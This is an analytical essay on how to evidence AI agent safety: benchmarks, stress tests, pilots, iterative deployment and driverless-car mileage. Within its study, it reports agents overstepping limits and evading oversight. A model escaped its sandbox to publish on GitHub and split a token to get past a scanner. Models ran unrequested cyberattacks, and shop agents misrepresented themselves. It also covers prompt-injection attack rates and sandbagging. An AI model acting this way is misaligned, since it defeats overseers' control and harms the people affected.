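The test must also include every cause of failure that occurs in use. For example, 300 staged attacks do not show how the refund agent handles two customers with the same name. The company must test the same system that it will release, and that system must behave in the test as it would in use. It may behave differently if the model recognises the test.

An agent can also pass a test for a reason that will not last. Li and colleagues describe WASP, a test of web agents in which attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases. The agents often lacked the skill to finish what the attacker wanted, which WASP's developers called "security by incompetence". A company that later installs a better model in the same architecture may lose this protection.

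The stress test is strong evidence when these conditions hold. The conditions are easiest to defend when the system is narrow and has a few known routes of attack, and when the evaluator can raise one kind of pressure in steps and check that failures become more common.

### A comparison of two models in simulation

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results from tests of OpenAI's models in a fully simulated environment. It recorded how often the models completed a cyberattack that nobody had requested, on targets outside the scope of their task. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, tested with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber activity switched off, did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. No responsible pilot could have produced this result. The Next Web reported the figures in *GPT-6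 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

The result shows that Astra can take such actions and sometimes does so without being asked. In this environment, Astra, the newer model, completed attacks outside its task more than four times as often as Sol. A developer could reasonably give Astra tighter permissions than Sol or monitor it more closely.

The comparison does not show how often either model would do this when customers use it, because that depends on how often real tasks offer a similar opportunity and on the safeguards in place. The figures count completed attacks, so they reflect both a model's inclination to go beyond its task and its skill at completing an attack. Sol may have been less inclined to go beyond its task, or less able to complete the attack once it had.

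A test can show which of two models is worse with far fewer runs than it needs to show how bad either one is. If each model had had 48 runs, for example, the percentages would correspond to 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, but each model's rate would still be quite uncertain, roughly 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol.

### Different tests, different rankings

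A buyer who compares agents by a single safety score may get a different ranking depending on the benchmark. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined whether one benchmark can replace another. They ran the benchmarks' official code on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Eighteen of these models had scores on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge, and their rankings differed widely across the three.

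The table shows four of the 18 models, with their ranks in brackets. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. The R-Judge column gives the share of safe records that the model recognised as safe.

| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 (1st) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.04 (18th) |
| o3-mini | 0.77 (4th) | 0.87 (joint 6th) | 0.97 (1st) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 (13th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.79 (6th) |
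| Mistral-Large | 0.24 (joint 17th) | 0.81 (9th) | 0.50 (14th) |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, has the best AgentHarm score, possibly in part because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. In almost every comparison, it followed planted instructions more often than the other models, and it classified nearly every safe record as unsafe.

Li and colleagues found a similar lack of agreement when they ran 12 models on four benchmarks. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

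Wang and colleagues also found a fault in R-Judge's main score, called F1. It combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches. In the current version, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690.

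Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than this, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree. Even o3-mini, the best at recognising safe records, scored 0.702.

Evaluators can fix a poor metric. For example, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores only 0.5 on balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records. The disagreement between rankings is harder to remove, but Wang and colleagues do not think it invalidates any of the benchmarks, since the benchmarks measure different behaviours. A safety claim about a specific harm needs a test of that harm, and it doesn't matter if a test of something else ranks the models differently.

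Scores on tests with similar aims were more closely correlated. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the result suggests that AgentHarm captures something stable about compliance but provides little evidence about other dangers.

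Small comparisons of models can also mislead. Among seven models, Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off, in which models with better AgentHarm scores tended to be worse at recognizing safe records (a correlation of −0.64). Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven from the same 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. They ran each model only once per benchmark, so their rankings might change somewhat in a repeat run.

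### Missing conditions and missing cases

Li and colleagues classified 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour, not counting R-Judge, in which no agent acts. In 34, agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with simplified or simulated tools. Four used real tools inside sealed containers, one used a language model to generate the tools' responses, and one ran on live systems. Of the 40, 26 gave the agent only a fixed, limited set of tools, and 24 measured safety but not useful work.

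This would matter less if sandboxes were generally harsher than real use, but they may be milder, which undermines the stress-test argument. Li and colleagues report consistently higher rates of unsafe behaviour on more realistic benchmarks than on less realistic ones that test similar risks. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of realism.

Evaluators reply that isolation protects bystanders, and that they can make an isolated test much more realistic. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 580 scenarios on three platforms that companies use to build agents. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which makes one of the three. They still simulated the tools' responses, and they discarded scenarios with several equally good solutions because those made scoring unstable. Discarding them is a sensible way to get consistent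 scores, but it leaves out a kind of task that agents meet in real work.

A realistic environment can still contain the wrong cases. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, tried to measure what existing benchmarks leave out. Their method, SafeAudit, has three steps:

- A language model turns a benchmark's unsafe cases into short rules, and the researchers keep a compact set that prevents all of those failures.
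- Another stage generates new cases for the same tools. The users in them are well-meaning or vague, and the danger comes from the way one tool call leads to the next.
- The agent receives the rules one by one and attempts the new cases. Any case that still ends unsafely after all the rules counts as one that the benchmark did not cover.

In one of these cases, the user wanted the agent to reply to an email about an invoice and include the payment link from that email. The agent replied in the right thread but took the link from another, possibly malicious, message.

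Chen and colleagues conclude that benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe interaction patterns uncovered, but the share depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. Across 12 environments and three small models, it ranged from 5.6% to 78.0%, and for AgentHarm it was always below 20%. Among stronger models tested on one benchmark, the uncovered share was 6.6% to 13.4% for GPT-5 and 27.8% to 46.4% for Qwen3-32B. A better model can apply a rule to situations the rule does not mention, and may be less likely to ignore a rule that fits.

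The percentage is a share of cases that a language model wrote to provoke failures, so it does not measure how often agents fail in ordinary work. It also cannot be a share of all possible unsafe behaviour, which Chen and colleagues describe as unbounded.

SafeAudit is a controlled evaluation, and defenders of this view can treat it as a way to improve other such tests. The evaluator adds the uncovered cases to the test and repeats the search. When Chen and colleagues generated more cases, the uncovered share rose at first and then levelled off. A plateau is some evidence that this method has found most of what it can find, but it doesn't rule out failures that another method or a customer might discover.

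### Scores and logs

Even on a suitable task, a score records only how the attempt ended. An agent that fails because of a typing error gets the same zero as one that fails because it deleted a colleague's work. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators must also read the logs of what the agent did, and they demonstrate this on τ-Bench Airline, a test of airline customer service.

The researchers began with tasks that almost every agent failed, or that better agents failed more often than worse ones. Language models flagged suspicious results, and the researchers checked each task by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 had errors: nine contradicted the airline's own policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the grading. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, on a measure that counts a task only if the agent succeeds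 in all five attempts.

Reading the logs also uncovered a weakness that wasn't visible in the overall scores and would matter to a retailer choosing a refund agent. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

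Some evaluators object that the way to fix a faulty test is to design a better one. Kirgis and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that anyone can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. Others hold that only outcomes matter, so a success by an unexpected route still counts. Kirgis and colleagues answer that tests are meant to predict behaviour elsewhere, and a lucky shortcut may not work in a slightly different setting.

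The objection about cost and reliability is harder to dismiss. Logs can run to millions of words, so evaluators use language models to read them, and those models make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that finding one kind of behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the task, and that people can check a sample of the models' verdicts. How much checking is enough depends on the claim. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes databases, but an evaluator who claims that it rarely does so needs to know how many cases the models missed. The retailer had the same problem with its human reviewers.

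### Asking a model and testing an agent

The cheapest safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do, without having it act. They often give it a list of answers to choose from. In one example, the model is a babysitter and must choose between keeping the child safe and exposing it to something lethal.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a model's questionnaire answers are poor evidence about an agent built on the same model. A questionnaire states the morally important facts in a few lines, while an agent has to pick them out of many messages and files. They imagine an agent at an AI company whose model is due to be replaced the next day. In a questionnaire, the model would read this and be asked whether it would secretly copy itself. The real agent would find the news in an email, among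 chat about lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and nobody would suggest copying as an option.

The harness can also change how a model behaves. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refuse harmful requests in conversation often carry them out when run as agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, who cite this finding, concede that the evidence is preliminary and that well-designed questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks in chat.

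R-Judge has a related limit, because it tests whether a model can recognise danger in a record of another agent's work. Li and colleagues describe another benchmark, SafePro, in which models could identify what was unsafe but often failed to use that knowledge when they acted.

Defenders of controlled evaluation can accept almost all of this criticism, because it is an argument for one kind of test over another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young want evaluators to place working agents in realistic situations with real opportunities to do wrong. They consider AgentHarm much better than a questionnaire, though they think nobody has yet shown that it measures what it should.

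They also propose a way to show that a test measures a dangerous tendency. Researchers can train a model to have the tendency and see whether the test detects it. If the test catches many such models, in different harnesses and situations, there is good reason to think it measures the tendency. This resembles planting known errors among the refund requests to check the reviewers, and it has the same weakness, because a tendency that researchers trained in may be easier to spot than one that arose by accident.

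### Showing that a system can, and showing that it cannot

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can set a minimum for a system's abilities but not a maximum, even with better tasks and scoring. Completing a task proves that the system can do it, but a system may fail because the evaluators did not find the right instructions, tools or training.

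Their main example is a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaws. When another team gave the same model a better harness, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times. Anyone who had relied on the first result would have badly underestimated the model's ability.

Barnett and Thiergart say that, for deliberate misuse, evaluators must be better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. The stress-test argument works against hostile users only under the same condition. The 300 staged attacks on the refund agent therefore support a claim about real fraud only if fraudsters cannot devise more effective ones.

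Evaluators have some advantages in that contest. They can test versions of a model without safety training, or train a model to reveal a dangerous skill. The UK institute had a similar advantage when it tested Astra without OpenAI's filters. Barnett and Thiergart accept that such access could in principle make misuse tests reliable, if attackers cannot steal the model and do the same. But they thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 were missing important threats, and doubted that evaluators could match the resources of a hostile state.

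Many safety claims do not require proof that a system is incapable of something. The retailer needs to know how often its agent will pay the wrong person, and an acceptance test can estimate that without testing everything the model could do if others used it.

The distinction between "can" and "cannot" matters most when the danger comes from the system's own aims. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with those of its developers, might use abilities that evaluators had failed to draw out, or deliberately underperform in a test. Evaluators can set traps that give a system what looks like a chance to do harm unobserved. A system that tries to do harm has revealed a problem, but one that doesn't may be safe or may have recognised the trap.

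## The view that pilots and gradual release should carry the claim

The 300 staged attacks on the refund agent cover only a kind of fraud the evaluator already knew about. Real customers will send requests she never imagined, through systems she could not fully copy. Advocates of pilots and gradual release therefore want to base a safety claim mainly on limited real use. They still run laboratory tests, but mostly to decide whether a first pilot is safe enough to begin.

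In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic justified an August 2025 trial of a browser agent by arguing that internal tests cannot reproduce the requests people make, the websites they visit or the way malicious content appears on them.

A small trial also limits the harm. If the refund agent can pay up to $100 per request and handles 2,000 requests, it can wrongly pay out at most $200,000, and staff would stop it long before it lost that much. Whatever goes wrong becomes a test case for the next version, before more customers depend on it.

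The arithmetic of gradual release depends on how fast the developer widens access. Suppose a stage of n requests produces no serious error, so that by the rule of three the true rate is at most 3/n. If the next stage is k times as large, the expected number of serious errors in it is at most

k × n × 3/n = 3k.

The n cancels out, so the limit depends only on how many times larger the next stage is. A retailer that goes from 2,000 requests to 20,000 accepts up to 30 serious errors on average, and one that goes from 2,000 to 4,000 accepts up to six. Starting from 2,000 requests, it takes seven doublings to pass 200,000 but only two tenfold increases to reach it. The calculation assumes that the agent stays the same and that the new requests resemble the old ones.

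### OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment

The best-known version of this view is OpenAI's principle of iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems one after another and learning from how each is used. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases this principle on a belief about how AI will progress. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden leap. If so, developers could prepare only by practising for the leap and treating existing systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant. OpenAI did this with its early language model GPT-2, which it at first withheld for fear of malicious use.

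OpenAI now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. It reasons that learning from the current system is the way to make the next one safe, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It also claims that release gives society time to adapt and lets people enjoy the benefits. OpenAI had said earlier that first-hand experience brought people into the debate about AI more effectively than discussion alone.

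This view covers wide public release as well as small pilots. OpenAI describes the public release of ChatGPT as a step to learn from, but acknowledges that people who expected a sudden leap saw it as a setback for safety.

It also qualifies the argument. Lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones, and OpenAI still assesses models before release. If a future model's risks outweighed its benefits, OpenAI might confine it to a restricted environment or to trusted users, or release only tools the model had developed.

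So the argument depends on whether one system's failures give useful warning of the next system's failures, and whether people can recover from them. Both conditions easily hold for a mistake like a wrong refund, but they would not both hold for a system that could do irreversible damage the first time it failed, however gradually it had been developed.

### The comparison with clinical trials

New drugs also reach people in stages. Researchers usually first give a drug to a few dozen people, mainly to find a tolerable dose and any obvious harms. They then give it to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work, and later to hundreds or thousands, often comparing it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a randomised trial. Monitoring continues after approval because some side effects are too rare to show up in even the largest trials.

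An agent's permissions can be increased in stages, like the dose in a trial. The refund agent might start by drafting decisions for staff, then make payments of up to $20, and later handle larger sums. Each stage needs only enough evidence to justify the next, which is why Carter and Woolson accept lower confidence in very early trials.

But the comparison with drug trials is weak, partly because a drug stays the same from the first phase to the last, whereas developers often replace an agent's model, instructions and tools between stages, or during one. Under Littlewood's strict rule, they would have to restart the count of successes after each important change.

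Trial participants also agree to take the drug and bear most of the risk. An agent's user may have agreed to a pilot, but the people who receive the agent's emails or share its database usually haven't. Unlike a drug for high blood pressure, an agent can also face attackers who adapt to it.

Drug trials and agent pilots also differ in who oversees them. In a large drug trial, an independent committee can often recommend stopping early, and a regulator examines the results before the drug goes on sale. A company that pilots its own agent typically designs the pilot, judges the outcome and decides on the release itself.

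### How to build a sound pilot

A sound pilot needs a written description of the task and of everything the agent may do. For the retailer, the description could allow one fixed version of the agent to issue refunds of up to $100, only to the card used for the order. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, in *AI Agents* (2026), suggests that a person approve higher-risk actions in advance. Review afterwards can be enough for lower-risk actions, as long as somebody can reverse the outcome and the people affected have a means of redress.

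Before the pilot begins, the retailer should also define a serious error, decide who will look for errors, and set how many will end the pilot. The choice of stopping rule involves a trade-off. The table gives the chance that a pilot of 2,000 independent requests stops early under two rules.

| True rate of serious errors | Stop at the first error | Stop at the second error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 18% | 2% |
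| 1 in 2,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 1 in 500 | 98% | 91% |

Stopping at the first error ends nearly one in five pilots of a fairly good agent. Stopping at the second almost never ends such a pilot, but it lets through nearly one in ten agents with an error rate of 1 in 500. If one error could cost a lot, the retailer should stop at the first or add a limit on total losses.

Without a rule fixed in advance, a retailer can run another pilot after a bad result. Suppose the true error rate is 0.15% and none of the engineers' repairs has any effect. Each pilot of 2,000 requests then has a 5% chance of finishing without an error, but a retailer that runs up to ten pilots has a 40% chance of getting a clean result. It could then report only that pilot and describe the earlier ones as preparation.

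The result is easier to judge against a baseline. If the retailer's own staff make a serious error in one of every 500 refunds, or 0.2%, an upper bound of 0.15% for the agent is encouraging. But reviewers must examine the staff's work as closely as the agent's, because unnoticed human errors would make the staff look better than they are.

Past records are a weak baseline if requests have since become harder or easier. Randomly assigning incoming requests to the agent or the staff gives a better comparison. With 2,000 requests each, the staff should make about four serious errors. Suppose they make exactly four and the agent makes none. If the two were equally reliable, the staff would make all four errors by chance one time in 16. This result would be only modest evidence that the agent is better, and the retailer would need a longer comparison to be sure.

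The pilot should end with a recorded decision to widen, repeat, change or stop the service. The record should include the version tested, the results, the person who decided and the limits set beforehand. Later readers can then check whether those limits changed.

### What published pilots have measured

Few published pilots of agents come close to this design. Anthropic's browser trial has some of the clearest restrictions. Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, also had a model run a shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes that trial, and a December report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers its second phase. Singapore's government tested agents for public services with Google, in what Fintech News Singapore calls a controlled environment. The closest British example with detailed results is in Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK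 Chat* (2026), although GOV.UK Chat only answers questions and takes no actions.

| Pilot | Size and duration | Main restrictions | What the organisers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser agent, from August 2025 | 1,000 users at first | Permission for each site; confirmation of high-risk actions; no financial, adult or pirate sites | Safety was a stated aim, but the published attack rates come from separate tests |
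| Shop, first phase, 2025 | One office, about a month | No real emails; people did the physical work | Mainly business ability |
| Shop, second phase, 2025 | Three cities, several months | A person had to approve purchases | Business results; staff also probed for weaknesses |
| Singapore sandbox, from August 2025 | Three uses, about four months | Controlled environment | Mainly usefulness; also a list of risks |
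| GOV.UK Chat, two pilots | 10,136 people on the web; 641 in an app for four weeks | Answers only from official guidance; filters against misuse | Accuracy, misuse, speed and satisfaction |

Before the browser pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases of prompt injection in the laboratory. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Willison (2025) called the lower figure "catastrophic" and doubted that anyone should release such a product without fully reliable protection. Anthropic ran these tests in a mode where the agent acts without asking, while the default settings required users to approve risky steps. For the pilot, Anthropic chose testers without safety-critical systems and advised them to keep the agent away from sensitive sites.

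Anthropic made the agent generally available to paying customers in 2026. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* supports that decision mostly with controlled tests. No attack in the original evaluation succeeded against any of three newer models, so Anthropic replaced it with an evaluation that uses stronger attacks. Without added safeguards, the stronger attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. With all current safeguards, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% did against Fable 5.

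The announcement gives no count of attacks or harmful actions among the pilot's users. Anthropic says that some of the attacks it trains its models on come from real-world monitoring, so use may well have improved the product, but readers cannot tell how much the pilot contributed. The pilot's agent also asked the user for approval by default, so the pilot did not test the released agent's arrangement, in which the agent approves many of its own actions and a second program checks them.

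The published accounts of the shop trials include much more about what went wrong. Andon Labs had already built a simulated vending business to test models. In the real office, the agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It sold metal cubes at a loss, and it announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. For a night and a morning, it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver products wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic never established what triggered this.

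Newer models, better tools and compulsory price checks made the second phase more profitable. But the agent was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which is illegal in the US, until an employee objected. It also tried to hire a staff member as a security officer for less than California's minimum wage. Neither problem would have shown up in the profit figures, but Anthropic found both in the agents' messages. A trial that mainly measures usefulness can therefore still produce evidence about safety if somebody reads the logs.

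Anthropic noticed that its staff gradually tired of trying to trick the agent, so a fall in successful tricks over those months could have come from their boredom as well as from better software. Anthropic then gave the agent to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who quickly manipulated it, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

In Singapore, the agent found faults that testers had planted on government websites, such as inactive pages and filler text. It also tested chatbots in several languages and helped with applications for social assistance. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore says that the chatbot testing was reliable though "not entirely error free". The agency names prompt injection as the most prominent cybersecurity risk because it could lead an agent to run an attacker's code. These findings help others design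 safeguards, but they do not support a numerical safety claim because the agency's summary gives no error rates.

Some government trials don't measure safety. The Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025) covered 2,500 licences over about four months and tested whether the tools made developers more productive. The Department for Work and Pensions (2026) evaluated Microsoft's Copilot on efficiency, job satisfaction and quality of work. Good results in such trials are a reason to want the product, but they aren't evidence that it is safe.

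### OpenAI pauses a long-running model

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes an internal trial of a model that could work on a problem alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access to the model and paused the trial after seeing failures that its earlier evaluations had not captured.

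Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one kept looking for a way round it. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the instructions for the public project it was working on were to submit results on GitHub. After about an hour, the model found a weakness in its sandbox and published its work on GitHub.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model because it had included a password-like token in its code. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran. It wrote that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI's safeguards checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something nobody would have approved.

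OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to keep track of its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out. A pilot that counts only actual damage would leave out such a near miss.

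OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks that followed. It did not publish the number of users or tasks, so nobody outside the company can use that record to calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious evasion. The replayed tasks had all gone wrong before, so they are weak evidence about new kinds of failure.

This is still the best recent example of what restricted use can add. OpenAI learned from it that its tests were too short and that its safeguards could not follow a plan spread over many steps. It is weaker evidence that only real use could have revealed these problems. The GitHub incident happened during an internal evaluation, and the token incident also involved a scored problem. A longer controlled test might have found both, and OpenAI has since built such tests.

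The case also shows that limited access may not cap the harm. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Although the disclosure did little damage, nobody could undo it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, written after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally also grow as the models become more capable. Limiting the number of users helps less if the agent can get past its permissions.

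### Whether a pilot can change the decision

Critics suspect that organisations run many pilots to build momentum for releases they have already decided on. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, made a related complaint that OpenAI's account of iterative deployment subtly favoured release unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Under such a rule, a short pilot would nearly always lead to release, because it would seldom produce that evidence.

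The pilots described here show signs of momentum. Anthropic called browser agents "inevitable" when it announced its trial. It concluded that it would not hire its first shopkeeping agent, but then opened shops in two more cities. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year. The Government Digital Service wrote that it was keen to make GOV.UK Chat public as soon as possible.

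A developer that wants its product to succeed can still get accurate results, and developers do sometimes act on unfavourable ones. OpenAI interrupted its trial and rebuilt its safeguards. The shop trials were experiments, and their organisers published the failures in detail. The later shops were partly meant to find more failures.

Anthropic's defence was that safety work on browser agents was urgent because other companies were already releasing them. This is a good reason to prefer a pilot to an immediate full release, but it doesn't show that full release should follow.

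The charge is fair when no possible result would have stopped the release. A developer can answer it by publishing the stopping rule before the first user starts and letting someone outside the product team apply it. The developer should also publish the results in enough detail for readers to apply a stricter limit. Anthropic and the British government have planned an agent for GOV.UK under a framework called "Scan, Pilot, Scale". Scaling is already the expected outcome in that name, so a published condition for not scaling would be especially useful.

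### What a pilot can establish about its own setting

A single confirmed incident in a pilot proves that the system can fail in that way under those conditions. A pilot can also estimate the rate of common failures well. The Government Digital Service reports that 90% of GOV.UK Chat's answers were accurate, and its reviewers assessed 1,338 answers in the app pilot. If the figure comes from a random sample of that size, the margin of error is under two percentage points. Many of the inaccurate answers were only incomplete, so the share that could have harmed someone is smaller than 10%, but the published results do not include it.

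GOV.UK Chat also resisted all 508 recorded attempts to make it give an inappropriate or harmful answer. By the rule of three, the true success rate for similar attempts is below about 0.6%, if the attempts were independent and staff would have noticed any success.

Pilots are also a good way to see how people and a system work together. In the web pilot, some users phrased questions so ambiguously that the assistant gave no answer, and the team taught it to ask for clarification. Others wanted an adviser who could see their personal records, which the service did not offer.

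Such findings can be reliable even when a survey figure from the same pilot is imprecise. The Government Digital Service reports that 73% of surveyed app users found the assistant useful. Its app study analysed 45 survey responses, and if the figure comes from those, the true share could be between about 59% and 84%.

If the system stays fixed and its work is thoroughly reviewed, a pilot can support a claim about that version, with those users, tasks and permissions, during that period. More evidence is needed to extend the claim to other settings, or to the same setting without the staff who reviewed the agent's work.

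## The view that only wide and varied use can show safety

A retailer that wants to make a stronger safety claim than its pilot supports could keep using the refund agent and recording the results. If the agent handled every refund for a year, the retailer would have a record of 3.65 million requests, from sale weeks and quiet weeks, regular customers and one-time buyers. Some people think that only a record like this can support a safety claim, and that laboratory tests and pilots can at most justify starting to collect one.

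They start from the formula for the probability of failure, Σ P(x) × F(x). The shares P(x) depend on who uses the agent, so they have to be measured in use. The agent's failures can also depend on details that a tester would not think to vary. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. An evaluator who writes each request in only one way cannot know how many customers write it in a way that makes the agent fail.

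People also supervise an agent differently once they are used to it, and a four-week pilot mostly measures how the agent performs with beginners. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they were still supervising it, but in a different way.

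Finally, claims about rare failures require a very large number of trials, spread over many users and periods.

### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Self-driving cars are the best-documented example, because companies measure their use in miles and crashes are fairly easy to count. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far these cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. They used human drivers in the US in 2013 as the comparison, when there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. All figures in the table are for 95% confidence, and the last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

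| What the cars have to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than this, after a run without any | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate to within 20%, if it is about this high | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below that of human drivers, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

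The first row uses the rule of three. The second uses the number of deaths needed to estimate a rate to within 20%, which is (1.96/0.2)², or about 96. At the rate for human drivers, 96 deaths occur in 8.8 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" before release. They called for other methods, such as simulation, and suggested that pilots may be an essential intermediate step. Advocates of wide use accept the arithmetic but conclude, more strictly, that nobody should claim self-driving cars are safe until they have driven the required miles.

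The mileage in the last row depends heavily on how much safer the cars are than human drivers. If they cause 5% fewer deaths instead of 20% fewer, the requirement rises from 11 billion miles to 215 billion. If they cause 80% fewer, an exact calculation of the same kind gives about 580 million miles. The human death rate also changes over time, and fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

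### What 271 million driverless miles have shown

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. That distance would support their claim about deaths only if nobody had died, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo's main comparison groups deaths with serious injuries.

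For more common outcomes, the record is strong:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It takes its figures for human drivers from police records for passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. An estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for them. Without that adjustment, its cars still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

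The figure for serious injuries is less precise than it looks because it is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

A large record can also show where a system is weak. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, nearly half of their total injury crashes, compared with an expected 169 for human drivers. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes also varies by city, from 90% in San Francisco to 71% in Phoenix, where human drivers have less than a third as many injury crashes per mile.

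Independent checks matter because Waymo sells the service and chose the methods. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) presents a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. The study found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. It compared 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers, according to CBT News.

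The results differed by city. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* lists crash rates 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) notes that inconsistent judgements about which crashes people would report may explain some of the variation. The institute judged only 22% of 736 crash reports likely to involve crashes that people would report, and just 64 crashes happened while the car was driving itself. If the 68% figure is based on those 64 crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone runs from about 59% to 75%.

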